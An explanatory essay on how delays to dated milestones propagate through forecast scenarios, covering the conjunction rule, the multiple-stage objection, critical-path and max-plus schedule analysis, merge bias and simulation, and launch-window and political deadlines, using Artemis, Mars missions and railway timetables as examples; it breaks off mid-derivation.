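# When a Forecast Milestone Slips: Does the Scenario Shift in Time or Break Down?

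## Scenarios, milestones and what can follow a missed date

In May 2019 NASA announced a schedule for its Artemis programme that ended with astronauts walking on the Moon in 2024. No landing took place that year, and NASA now aims for 2028.

A scenario is a forecast told as a sequence of linked events, usually with dates. For example, *NASA unveils schedule for 'Artemis' 2024 Moon mission* (AFP, 2019) describes NASA's plan for an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2020, a crewed one in about 2022, and a landing in 2024, with the astronauts stopping on the way at a small station in lunar orbit. Engineers write scenarios as plans and roadmaps, and forecasters write them as stories, such as *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how AI might develop, published in 2025.

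A milestone is an event in a scenario, defined clearly enough that anyone can check whether it happened by a given date. "Astronauts land on the Moon by the end of 2024" is a milestone, but "Interest in the Moon revives" is too vague to check by any date. Whether a milestone is late also depends on which plan set the date. NASA (2020) described the 2024 target as more than four years ahead of its earlier plans, so the landing was previously planned for roughly 2028.

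How a missed milestone affects later steps in a scenario depends on how the steps are connected, and Artemis shows two common arrangements. A conjunctive step needs all of its preconditions, so it waits for the latest of them. Dinner (2026), in *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027*, lists three things a lander must do before it carries a crew: take on propellant in Earth orbit, which no spacecraft has yet done with the very cold fuels involved; land on the Moon and lift off again with nobody aboard; and keep people alive. It must do all three. A step with alternative routes needs only one of them to succeed, so it waits only for the earliest. NASA has hired both SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers, and one working lander is enough.

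### The conjunction rule

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each is 80% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten such steps it is 11%. By the conjunction rule, adding a step can never make a scenario more probable, because every case in which the longer scenario happens is also a case in which the shorter one happens.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it feel more probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in the coming year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown as many. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more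 likely, yet the second group's average estimate was 3.1% and the first group's was 2.2%.

Professionals did no better when Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them working analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The average estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 was 0.14%. For the version that included a Russian invasion of Poland as well, the average was 0.47%. Each participant saw only one version and answered on a coarse scale, so the size of the gap means little. The finding is the direction of the gap, which was the same for a third pair of questions about oil consumption.

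Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and the first, higher figure pulls up their estimate of the second. They also noticed that judging by scenarios favours an outcome reached by a run of likely steps, such as a plan that succeeds, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan that fails. A dated scenario therefore tends to seem more likely to hold than it is, and the first missed date surprises people more than it should. If a scenario has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening on time, at least one will be late about two times in three.

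### On the date, or at some time

The 33% figure is incomplete without a definition of "happen". It could be the probability that every step happens on its date or the probability that every step happens at some time, and people often confuse the two.

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of arriving by its date if the earlier ones did. The chance that the whole timetable holds is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. Suppose each step also has a 98% chance of arriving eventually, once the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole sequence is eventually completed is 0.98^5, or about 90%. A critic who says the scenario will probably miss a date and a defender who says it will probably come true are therefore both right.

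How much a missed date should lower confidence in a scenario depends on the gap between D, the chance that every step happens on time, and E, the chance that every step happens eventually. Every run that is on time also finishes, so once a date has slipped, the chance of finishing is (E − D) / (1 − D). If D is 33% and E is 90%, that chance is about 85%, five points lower than before the slip.

Suppose instead that a step which misses its date hardly ever happens later, so that each step has an 80% chance of happening on time and an 83% chance of ever happening. E, the chance of eventually finishing, is then 39%, and it falls to 10% after a slip. The timetable is as likely to hold as before, but a missed date now leaves little chance of finishing, where before it was a minor setback. These figures assume we know only that some date slipped. Knowing which date it was, and why, would change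 them again.

### The multiple-stage objection

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages has a bad name in some quarters, largely because of one forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each. By late March 2016 Trump had survived four. The same arithmetic left him a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while prediction markets stood at 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. Trump won the nomination, and Silver published a long postmortem, as Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune*. According to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver argued there that the starting estimate should have been 10–12%,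 which is about 69% a stage. The seemingly small increase from 50% to 69% at each stage makes the total about seven times larger.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and reasoning, drew a general objection from the case. He argued that if a forecaster breaks any outcome into enough stages and gives each a moderate probability, the product will be small, however likely the outcome actually is. In the online dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, 24 stages at 95% each multiply to 29%. For the total to be 90%, each stage would need a probability of 99.6%, which most people are too cautious to assign.

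Part of the understatement comes from correlation between the steps. Suppose that progress in a field is either generally quick or generally slow, with even odds. If it is quick, each of five steps is 95% likely; if it is slow, each is 65% likely. Each step is then 80% likely on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 33% chance of all five. The true chance is 44%, because the steps tend to succeed together. Once four have succeeded, the field is probably a quick one, and the fifth step is 90% likely. A forecaster can allow for this by asking how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky argues that few people manage this. For example, they picture Trump winning the early primaries but still judge the later ones with the beliefs they held in August.

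The rest comes from alternative routes. If each of the five steps has a second, independent route with a 50% chance of working, each step's chance rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance of all five rises from 33% to 59%. Trump's sixth stage shows a simpler version of the same mistake, because he already had enough delegates and there was no convention fight to survive.

The multiplication itself is valid. As one reply to the dialogue points out, the chance of four events all happening is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The errors come from treating optional stages as necessary and from failing to update the later probabilities on the earlier stages. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the blogger jefftk (2016) makes a fair defence of a staged estimate that Yudkowsky had held up as an egregious example. The estimate concerned cryonics, the freezing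 of people at death in the hope of reviving them. Its probabilities were conditional, and jefftk saw only one serious path from freezing to revival, so there were few alternatives to leave out. Businesses use the method daily to predict what share of people will complete every step to a purchase, and jefftk reports that it beats guessing the total directly. Yudkowsky calls the method doomed, but two famous examples, Trump and cryonics, are thin evidence for that, and cryonics has not had an outcome yet.

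The objection to multiplying stage probabilities holds when each probability is estimated without regard to the other stages, or when the final stage can be reached in ways the list omits. It does not apply to a carefully calculated product presented as the chance that events will follow the scenario as written. Presenting that product as the chance of reaching the final stage is a mistake, because that stage can be quite likely even when the full sequence is very unlikely.

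### Five things that can follow a slip

In an invented example, an island council begins building a pier on 1 January 2029. The council's scenario has the pier finished on 1 January 2030, a ferry service starting from it on 1 July 2030, and a hotel opening for the ferry's passengers on 1 January 2031. The pier takes fifteen months instead of twelve and opens on 1 April 2030.

If the ferry crews need only three months of practice at the pier and the council had allowed six, the ferry still starts in July. This is an absorbed delay, meaning that slack in the schedule covers the delay and later dates do not move. Slack is the amount by which a step can run late before it holds up anything after it.

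If the crews need the full six months, the ferry and the hotel both start three months late. This is a shift, because all later dates move by the same amount.

Perhaps, though, the pier was late because the island has too few builders, and the ferry terminal and the hotel need those same builders. Every interval then takes a quarter longer than forecast, as the pier did. In a stretch like this, all intervals lengthen by the same factor, so later dates move by more than earlier ones. The pier is three months late, the ferry four and a half, and the hotel six.

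Or the ferry company loses patience and pulls out, and the hotel's owner arranges for seaplanes to bring the guests. The hotel still opens, a month late. This is a reroute, in which the scenario still reaches a later stage, but through different steps from those in the forecast.

Last, suppose the owner's bank will lend only if a ferry is running by 1 August 2030. The ferry starts in October, so the offer has lapsed and nobody builds the hotel. This is a break, meaning that the later stage no longer follows because something it needed has expired, changed or been overtaken.

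| | Ferry starts | Hotel opens |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1 July 2030 | 1 January 2031 |
| Absorbed delay | 1 July 2030 | 1 January 2031 |
| Shift | 1 October 2030 | 1 April 2031 |
| Stretch | mid-November 2030 | 1 July 2031 |
| Reroute | never | 1 February 2031 |
| Break | 1 October 2030 | never |

In every row below the forecast, the pier opens three months late. To tell which row the island is in, you also need to know about crew training, builders and the terms of a loan. The same delay can affect later milestones differently. In the last row, the ferry only shifts to a later date, but the hotel is lost.

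Artemis has also been a mixture of stretch and reroute. The crewed flight around the Moon was due about two years after the uncrewed one but came three and a half years after, on 1 April 2026, which looks like a stretch. The reroute was already under way. In February, NASA (2026) had changed Artemis III from the landing mission to a docking test in Earth orbit in 2027, and moved the landing to Artemis IV in 2028. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said then that a docking test by the middle of 2027 would allow one landing attempt early in 2028 and another late in the year. In April he told Congress to expect the test in late 2027, which leaves less time before the early attempt but still allows the later one. By October the test was back to the summer, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA had still not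 chosen between the two landers, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that the agency was waiting for tests to make the choice obvious. The landing has stayed in 2028 throughout, at least officially.

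## How a delay travels through dependent steps

How much a late docking test would delay NASA's Moon landing depends largely on how much spare time the plan leaves between them. Since the late 1950s, engineers have had a standard way to calculate spare time, called the critical path method. It needs only a list of steps, how long each one takes, and which steps each one has to wait for.

### The critical path

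In an example plan with four steps, A takes 12 months and B takes 18, and both begin at month 0. C can begin only when A and B are both finished, and it takes 6 months. D follows C and takes 12 months.

Working forwards gives the earliest dates. A ends at month 12 and B at month 18. C is a conjunctive step, so it starts when the later of A and B ends, at month 18, and finishes at month 24. D then runs from month 24 to month 36.

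To keep the end at month 36, D has to start by month 24. C therefore has to start by month 18, and A and B have to finish by then. B finishes exactly at month 18, while A finishes at month 12 and has six months of slack. B, C and D have no slack and form the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps (18 + 6 + 12 = 36).

If A runs 4 months late, it ends at month 16. C still can't start until B finishes, so D still ends at month 36. If A runs 10 months late, it ends at month 22, C runs from month 22 to month 28, and D ends at month 40, 4 months late. In general, a delay of d months in A delays the end by d − 6 months, or not at all if d is 6 or less. Any delay in B, C or D delays the end by the same amount.

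After the 10-month slip, the longest chain runs through A, and B has 4 months of slack. Delays on parallel paths do not add up, so if B is also 3 months late, the end date does not move any further. C's start depends only on whichever of A and B finishes later.

Delays along a single path add up. The US Government Accountability Office's *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) gives an example from building a house. A crew digs a trench and lays a sewer, and then an inspector checks it. The two jobs share four days of slack, so if the crew finishes three days late, the inspector has one day of slack left.

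The sewer example also shows why schedulers use two measures of slack. Total float is how late a step can be without delaying the whole project, and free float is how late it can be without delaying the next step. The digging has four days of total float and no free float, so if the crew runs two days late, the inspection is also two days late, but the house is not delayed. A scenario could likewise miss several milestones in a row without delaying its final date.

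A schedule can show slack that doesn't exist. When GAO examined the schedule for an air traffic system at the Federal Aviation Administration, 325 of the 481 remaining activities appeared to have more than 1,000 days to spare. Most of them led to a final milestone that the schedulers had barred from starting before July 2016, and the spare days did not reflect real flexibility. More often, a very large amount of slack means that someone has left out a dependency. Scenarios written as stories are prone to this because they seldom list what each event needs. If the four-step plan omitted the fact that C needs A, then A could be five years late without appearing to matter.

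### Why a delay cannot grow as it is passed on

The critical path method uses two operations. It takes the latest of several finish times, and it adds a duration. Alternative routes bring in one more, taking the earliest of several times. Mathematicians call a network that needs only the maximum and addition a max-plus system, and one that needs the minimum too a min-max system. Suppose that all the durations are fixed, that steps wait only for events, and that every chain begins with some input from outside, such as a start date or a delivery. Then:

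- if every input is c months late, every output is exactly c months late;
- if one input is c months late, each output is late by somewhere between 0 and c months.

Let f(x) be the time of some output when the inputs arrive at times x. Adding c to both p and q adds c to max(p, q), to min(p, q), and to p plus a fixed duration. Since f consists only of these operations, f(x + c) = f(x) + c, which is the first result. None of the operations gives an earlier time when its inputs are later, so f never falls when an input rises. Let x′ be the same inputs as x, except that one is c later. Then x ≤ x′ ≤ x + c, and so f(x) ≤ f(x′) ≤ f(x + c) = f(x) + c. The output therefore moves later by at least 0 and at most c.

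An overrun in the middle of the network also counts as an input, because it enters the network as a late finish. If several steps overrun, the result applies to each in turn, so the end is late by no more than the sum of the overruns. In the four-step plan, if every step takes 3 months longer than forecast, D ends at month 45. That is 9 months late, 3 for each step on the critical path, which is less than the total overrun of 12 months.

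One late step can therefore cause a shift, but it cannot cause a stretch, which needs fresh lateness at step after step.

The same two properties appear in pure mathematics. In *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Homogeneous, Monotone Functions*, Gaubert and Gunawardena call a function "topical" if adding a constant to every input adds it to every output and later inputs never give earlier outputs. Given two sets of times, such a function never increases the largest difference between corresponding times. They also cite a converse, which is more useful for diagnosing a scenario. A function with the first property avoids increasing that difference only if it also has the second. So if a delay grows and nothing else has gone wrong, either the calendar matters, as it does for a launch window or a race against a rival, or a later input somewhere in the network produces an earlier output.

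The latter happens in queues, although it sounds perverse. Say two teams share a test facility on a first-come, first-served basis. The first team needs it for one month and will be ready at month 5. The second needs it for ten months and will be ready at month 6. The first team is then done at month 6 and the second at month 16. If the first team is two months late, it finds the facility busy until month 16 and finishes at month 17, eleven months later than planned. If the second team were also two months late, the first would finish at month 8, so the second team's delay would bring the first team's finish forward by nine months. *Piecewise Affine Dynamical Models of Timed Petri Nets* (2020), which is about emergency call centres, makes a similar distinction, attributing good behaviour to networks of waiting events that have no priority rules.

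Some studies of large projects seem to contradict the result. Curran, Guven and colleagues argue in *Cascading Effects* that a delay in one task may lead to larger delays in the tasks after it. They point to a study of an infrastructure project with more than 65,000 tasks, in which slack calculations underestimated the chance that a delay would spread. Both may happen in real projects, but dependencies alone cannot explain them. A late task can also pull a crew away from other work, lose its place in a queue or force a redesign, and a chart of task dependencies leaves out these effects.

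### Railway timetables

Railways are useful for studying how delays shrink, because trains run late every day and planners deliberately build slack into the timetable. Goverde and Odijk (2002), in *Performance evaluation of network timetables using PETER*, modelled the Dutch intercity network of 2000–2001 as a max-plus system with 317 departures and 70 stations. Each train leaves at its scheduled time or once its own earlier run and any connecting trains have arrived, whichever is later. A train that would normally be ready four minutes early can therefore arrive four minutes late and still leave on time.

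For any two trains, the model finds the route between them with the least slack. A delay to the first train can reach the second only if it exceeds that slack. For the intercity from Amersfoort to Duivendrecht, the slack was zero for a delay leaving Apeldoorn, a short way back along the line, and four minutes for a delay leaving Enschede, because the train then had more of the journey left to catch up. For a delay to a connecting train from The Hague, it was 19 minutes.

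Goverde and Odijk then made all twenty intercity trains leaving Utrecht in a particular hour ten minutes late. The delays reached 43 stations and held up 13 other trains by an average of about five minutes. After three hours, no delays remained.

Delays die out like this only while the network has slack. The tightest loop, between Schiphol airport and Groningen, needed at least 55 minutes and 12 seconds per round, and the timetable allowed an hour. If it had needed 62 minutes, each round would have started two minutes later than the one before, and the lateness would have grown all day even without a disruption. That growth would not contradict the max-plus result, because each round would add a new two-minute delay. Goverde (2010), in *A delay propagation algorithm for large-scale railway traffic networks*, separates structural delays from initial ones and discusses "delay explosion" as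 one way a timetable can behave.

Slack has a price. Dutch planners added about 7% to the shortest possible running time of each passenger train, according to Kroon, Dekker and Vromans (2005), in *Cyclic Railway Timetabling*. The extra time makes journeys longer on paper, occupies track, and needs more staff and trains. It is also easy to put in the wrong place. In their model, a train's delay at the end of a trip is

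delay = max(0, earlier delay + new disturbance − slack on this trip).

Suppose a train makes two trips and has four minutes of slack to divide between them. If a three-minute delay happens on the first trip, slack on that trip keeps the train on time at both stations, but with the slack on the second trip, the train is late at the first station. If the delay happens on the second trip, slack on the first doesn't help, because the train has already arrived early and waited.

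To minimise the average delay over all stations, Kroon and colleagues conclude that planners should put somewhat more of the slack on the first trips than they usually do, because avoiding a delay early also avoids it at every later station. If only the final arrival matters, the formula puts all the slack on the last trip, where it can make up for any earlier delay. Similarly, forecasters should pad the early steps if they expect readers to check each milestone, and the end if they only want to be right about the final date.

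Early slack in a train timetable is wasted because trains may not leave ahead of schedule. When a step can start as soon as its preconditions are met, finishing it early lets the next step start early too, unless that step also depends on something else that isn't finished.

### Merge bias

Nobody knows in advance how long each step will take. Suppose two independent paths meet at step C, and each is equally likely to finish two months early or two months late. C can't start until both paths finish, so it starts two months early only if both are early, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it starts two months late. C therefore starts a month late on average, even though the average delay on each path is zero.

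This is merge bias. Because C must wait for both paths, a delay on either one holds it up, while an early finish on only one doesn't help. C is never later than the later of its two paths, so merge bias does not amplify delays. The bias reverses if C needs only one of the two paths. C then starts two months late one time in four, and a month early on average.

GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* uses the example of a house's electrical and plumbing tests, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%. Adding a third test at 60%, for the furnace and air conditioning, lowers it to 22%. If one test finishing on time were enough, the chance of success would be 84% with two tests and 94% with three.

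The same source describes the schedule for the US Coast Guard's third National Security Cutter, which had 3,920 activities left in February 2011. Its managers had recently identified one risk to the schedule, "test or installation phase failure". The shipbuilder, Northrop Grumman, was most worried about the preliminary delivery milestone, which was already five days behind and had 57 paths of activities converging on it. If each path had been 99% likely to be on time, independently of the rest, the chance of all 57 being on time would have been 56%, and at 95% each it would have been 5%. Nobody ran a risk analysis because the contract did not require one, though officials promised one for the next ship.

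These two percentages are rough, since the 57 paths were surely not independent and some probably had slack. According to GAO, the size of the bias depends on how much slack there is just before the milestone, how risky the paths are, and how many there are. In the four-step plan, A has six months of slack, so A and B meeting at C creates little bias unless A's duration is very uncertain. Paths that the planner has timed to finish together create the most bias, and a tidy scenario has many of them.

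The likely delay at a merge depends on how much the paths' durations vary as well as on how many paths there are. *JCL in a Nutshell* (Druker, 2010), a presentation for cost analysts, gives the example of a satellite with five components built at the same time. Each component takes 100 days on average, with a standard deviation of 30 days. The chance that all five are finished by day 100 is 3%, and the satellite takes about 135 days on average because it has to wait for the slowest component. Its cost is the sum of the component costs, so it stays centred on the estimate.

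Merge bias may help explain an odd pattern that Curran and colleagues found in a US defence programme. On a typical team, the great majority of tasks took no longer than planned, yet such programmes keep slipping. Two other causes, which the paper mentions but leaves aside, could also produce this pattern. Teams may mark tasks as finished when they are not, and planners may forget work that has to be added later.

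A chain of steps can also drift late without any merges. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) found that in one residential building project, far more tasks were reported as taking exactly as long as estimated than chance would explain, and attributed this to people reporting early finishes as on time. If those people also wait for the planned date before handing over their work, the next step gains nothing from early finishes but is delayed by every late one.

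### Simulating a schedule

Multiplying probabilities works for a single merge of independent paths, but a real schedule has many merges, and the paths into them share steps. The Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), a 1959 method that treats durations as uncertain, avoids this difficulty by calculating the chance of finishing on time from the critical path alone. It therefore misses merge bias, and the errors can be large. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project whose manager would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The error is worst where several parallel paths have similar lengths and very uncertain durations.

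Calculating the end date for every combination of durations avoids the error. In this example of the four-step plan, A takes 8, 12 or 22 months and B takes 14, 18 or 22, with each duration equally likely. C always takes 6 months and D always takes 12. The table gives the month in which D ends.

| | B takes 14 | B takes 18 | B takes 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 8 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
| A takes 12 | 32 | 36 | 40 |
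| A takes 22 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

D ends by month 36, as planned, in four of the nine cases (44%), while B on its own is on time in two cases out of three. On average, D ends at about month 37. Despite its six months of slack, A alone sets the end date in two of the nine cases and ties with B in another. Managers who watched only the plan's critical path would miss these cases. For this reason, GAO warns that the path most likely to delay a programme may not be the critical path in its schedule.

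Ten steps with three possible durations each would already give 59,049 combinations, and a real schedule may have thousands of steps. Analysts use a computer to take a random sample of the combinations instead, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* explains how it works for the house:

1. Ask people who know the work for the shortest, most likely and longest duration of each activity. Installing the drywall, for example, takes 3, 4 or 6 days.
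2. Turn each set of three numbers into a probability distribution, usually a triangle that peaks at the most likely value.
3. Draw one duration at random for each activity, and work out the critical path and the finish date from those durations.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each finish date comes up.

If every step took its most likely duration, the house would be finished on 10 February. In the simulation, it was finished by then only about 7% of the time. The expected finish date was 25 February, and a builder who wanted a 70% chance of keeping a promise would have had to promise 2 March.

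Merge bias explains only part of that gap. GAO gives estimates for seven of the activities, from installing drywall to tiling. If each took its most likely time and they followed one another, they would take 20 days. Their shortest times add up to 14 days and their longest to 29, so they have more room to overrun than to save time, and their average total is 21 days. The same thing happens in a chain of steps with no merges, so a scenario that gives the most likely duration for each step will tend to be early even without merge bias.

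The simulation's results depend entirely on its inputs, so they leave out any step the planner forgot and any dependency nobody drew. As GAO points out, managers also cannot use the results to identify which risks are behind a late finish, because a single six-day estimate for the drywall may cover missing materials, slow workers, bad weather and a design change.

### Steps that run late together

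A simple simulation draws each duration independently, so quick steps tend to offset slow ones. In practice, the same cause often delays several steps. GAO's example is a new technology that proves less mature than the planners assumed, which makes design, fabrication and testing all take longer. This correlation affects merging paths differently from a chain of steps.

Correlation between paths reduces the bias where they merge. Druker imagines two friends driving separately to a restaurant, each with a 50% chance of being there by 5.30. If their journey times are independent, the chance that both are on time is 25%. If the same traffic delays them both, giving a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 33%. If they share a car, it is 50% and there is no bias. For the satellite, a correlation of 0.3 between the components cuts the average from about 135 days to 129.

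When steps follow one another, positive correlation between their durations widens the range of possible total times without changing the average. Four such steps, each with a standard deviation of 3 months, have a combined standard deviation of 6 months if their durations are independent and 12 months if they are perfectly correlated.

The four-step plan shows both effects. Suppose C takes 4, 6 or 8 months and D takes 8, 12 or 16, again with each duration equally likely. If all four steps are independent, the average end is about month 37, and the chance of the worst possible end, month 46, is 6%. If the steps are always all short, all medium or all long, the average end is exactly month 36, as planned, but the chance of ending in month 46 rises to a third. The chance of the best possible end, month 26, also rises to a third, from about 2%.

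When GAO added a 90% correlation between related trades to the simulation of the house, the middle estimate moved only from 25 to 24 February, but the date the builder had an 80% chance of meeting moved from 4 to 9 March. Ignoring correlation therefore has little effect on a central date, but it makes a forecast understate how late things might get. GAO chose the 90% by judgement, because analysts seldom have data on correlations. Druker suggests 30% when no better information is available.

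Trietsch and Baker tested the usual assumption that task durations are independent against records of two groups of real projects, one of nine and one of five. In the group of nine, eight projects would have missed deadlines that PERT set to give a 90% chance of finishing on time. The main reason was that the original estimates were too optimistic, and the second was the assumption of independence.

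The group of five projects is better evidence about independence. For each project, PERT's assumptions imply a probability that its steps would take no longer in total than they really did. If the assumptions held, these probabilities would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, but two were below 1% and one was above 99%. Under those assumptions, the chance of three out of five being that close to 0 or 100% is less than one in ten thousand. Five projects is a small sample, but optimistic estimates can't easily explain this result, because two of the three extreme projects were much faster than forecast.

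Their remedy is to multiply the duration of every step in a project by a single shared factor, on top of each step's own random variation. The shared factor matters most in long plans. In the data they examined, the standard deviation of a step's duration was typically about as large as its mean. If a hundred such steps of equal average length were independent, their total would be uncertain by only about 10%, because overruns and early finishes would mostly offset each other. But if the shared factor is uncertain by 30%, the total is uncertain by at least 30%, however many steps there are.

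Making every step take 1.25 times as long would produce the same stretch as the shortage of builders on the island. This can happen even if the dependencies don't enlarge any delay, because every step adds its own.

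## Steps tied to the calendar or to a rival

The finding that dependencies cannot enlarge a delay applies only when every step is event-driven, meaning that it starts once it has what it needs, whatever the date. The island's ferry crews, for example, can begin practising on any day the pier is ready. A step is calendar-bound if the date itself affects when it can start, how fast it goes or whether it can happen at all. One such step can turn a delay of a few weeks into a delay of two years, or eliminate it.

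### Launch windows

Earth and Mars line up for a journey only about every 26 months, so a spacecraft that misses one launch window has to wait for the next. NASA's Perseverance rover was due to launch on 17 July 2020. Crane trouble at the launch pad and then a doubtful sensor reading on the rocket delayed the launch by 13 days, to 30 July, according to Dunn (2020), in *NASA delays Mars rover launch again with 2 weeks left to fly*. The delay used up half of the launch window but didn't change the landing date, because NASA had fixed that date in advance and a later departure only shortened the journey. NASA (2020) had announced a landing on 18 February 2021 when the launch was still planned for 20 July, and Perseverance landed on that date. If the trouble had lasted past mid-August, the rover would have had to wait until 2022, at a cost of close to $500 million.

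InSight, a NASA lander built to study the interior of Mars, was due to launch in March 2016, but NASA stopped preparations in December 2015 because the lander's main instrument, a seismometer, had a vacuum leak. The next launch window opened on 5 May 2018, so the launch slipped by 26 months, and would have done so even if the repair had taken only six. NASA (2016) put the extra cost at $153.8 million, on top of a budget of $675 million. The agency had considered cancelling the mission, according to Scientific American's *NASA Reschedules Troubled Mars InSight Mission to 2018*.

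Suppose a spacecraft is due to be ready *s* months before its launch window closes, and the work runs *d* months late. If *d* is no more than *s*, the spacecraft still makes its window. If *d* exceeds *s* by up to 26 months, the launch is 26 months late. With two months of slack, a one-month overrun doesn't delay the launch, but overruns of three months and twenty months both delay it by 26 months.

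Launch windows 26 months apart can lengthen delays on average because planners aim for a particular window and usually leave only a modest margin before it. If the margin is two months and the work has a one-in-four chance of overrunning by more than that, the launch is on average at least six and a half months late. If the slack were instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 26 months, windows would not lengthen delays on average. A one-month overrun would miss the window one time in 26 and delay the launch by 26 months when it did, for an average delay of one month. Because a spacecraft leaves either on time or at least 26 months late, a forecaster should give the chance of catching each window instead of a single expected date.

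The edges of a launch window can move a little. NASA extended the last launch date for Perseverance from 5 August to 11 August and then to 15 August or slightly later, according to CBS News' *Launch of next Mars rover slips to July 30*.

### The ExoMars rover

The European Space Agency's (ESA) Rosalind Franklin rover has missed three launch windows and is now due to leave ten years after its original date. Its drill can reach two metres below the Martian surface, where traces of ancient life may have survived. The rover is part of the ExoMars programme. NASA was an early partner but left, and the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, took its place, according to *European Space Agency suspends Mars rover launch on Russian rocket*. A Russian rocket was to launch the rover in 2018, and a Russian platform was to land it.

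In May 2016 the two agencies moved the launch to July 2020. ESA's *Second ExoMars mission moves to next launch opportunity in 2020* (2016) attributes the delay to late industrial work in Europe and Russia and late deliveries of scientific instruments. The delay gave every team about two more years, which wasn't enough. By March 2020 engineers had installed all the flight hardware, but the agencies wanted more tests of the finished spacecraft and its software, and the coronavirus epidemic had made it nearly impossible for their experts to visit the companies involved. ESA's *ExoMars to take off for the Red Planet in 2022* (2020) announced a new launch window of August to October 2022.

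By 2022 the rocket, the rover and the two modules that would carry it to Mars and down to the surface had all passed their flight readiness reviews, according to ESA. But Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and ESA's member states imposed sanctions. ESA's *ExoMars suspended* (2022) explains that the agency's council suspended cooperation with Russia on the mission in March. By July the council had told the director general to end it.

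Russia had been supplying the rocket, the landing platform and the small radioactive heaters that keep the rover warm. *ESA Firmly Says No to ExoMars Launch This Year* (2022) reports that ESA could not be ready for the 2024 window, leaving 2026 or 2028. In November 2022 the member states decided to carry on without Russia, and in May 2024 NASA agreed to provide the launch, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA’s Mars Rover to Launch Aboard SpaceX Falcon Heavy in 2028*. European companies are building a new landing platform. NASA is also supplying the lander's braking engines, the heaters and part of one instrument, and its *Rosalind Franklin Support and Augmentation (ROSA) Project* (2026) gives the launch date as no earlier than late 2028. By October 2026, engineers had practised driving a twin of the rover off its lander more than 20 times, and ESA's *ExoMars rover twin rehearses first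 drive* (2026) still gave 2030 as the year the real rover would start work on Mars.

The delay therefore began as two ordinary slips, each lengthened by the wait for the next launch window in the 26-month cycle. The plan then changed, so the rover has the same purpose but will get to Mars with a different partner, rocket and lander.

The delay itself did much of the damage. A rover launched in 2020 would have reached Mars before the invasion, so sanctions could not have stopped its launch. If each 26-month wait carried a 15% chance (an invented figure) that a mission would lose something essential, such as a partner or its funding, its chance of getting through the five waits between 2018 and 2028 would be 44%. Missing a launch window can therefore be dangerous even though windows reopen regularly.

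### Windows that close for good

Launch windows to Mars open about every 26 months, but many political opportunities return on different terms or not at all. In the United States, a bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its two-year term lapses. Its supporters have to start again in the next Congress, where the other party may have the majority.

The US Congress writes regular spending bills each year. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that NASA reorganised its departments and budget structure in 2026, but too late and in too little detail for a Senate subcommittee to include the changes in its draft bill for 2027. The next regular chance is the bill for 2028, so a delay of a few months may become a delay of a year.

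The money can also expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026) would give the International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports, $590 million for the year ending on 30 September 2027. The agency could keep $102 million of that for another year but would have to commit the rest by the deadline or lose it. A project that was not ready to sign contracts until November 2027 would need Congress to approve the money again.

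The Rosalind Franklin rover now depends on these windows as well as on the alignment of the planets. The White House's 2027 budget request would end NASA's part in the mission, according to Payload's *SpaceX Won A Mars Mission That Might Get Cancelled*. Appropriators in both houses of Congress have proposed far more money for NASA than the White House requested, but by mid-November neither house had passed its bill. If the rover misses its launch in late 2028, it will have to wait until about the end of 2030. By then the United States will have a new president, who takes office in January 2029 and may support the mission more or less than the current one does.

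An agreement's end date can make a forecast step permanently impossible. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, allowed only one extension, of up to five years. The two governments used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A scenario in which they extend it again is impossible as written. The nearest substitute is a new treaty, which would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

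If a step misses its last window, the steps that depend on it can't happen, but people can often extend deadlines that people set. Congress regularly passes temporary funding when its spending bills are late, and the bank on the island could renew its loan offer. When a scenario misses such a deadline, a forecaster should ask who could extend it, and whether they would still want to, before concluding that the later stages can't happen.

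### When the speed of the work depends on the date

Even a step that can start at any time may go faster or slower depending on when it starts. Suppose a stage needs a fixed amount of work, W, and that a team can do r(t) units of work a year at time t. If the stage starts at time s, it ends at the time T for which

∫ₛᵀ r(t) dt = W.

In words, the work rate, added up from the start of the stage to its end, has to reach W.

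Suppose the rate is one unit a year at time 0 and doubles every year, so that r(t) = 2ᵗ, and that the stage needs one unit. The integral of 2ᵗ from s to T is (2ᵀ − 2ˢ) / ln 2. Setting this equal to 1 gives

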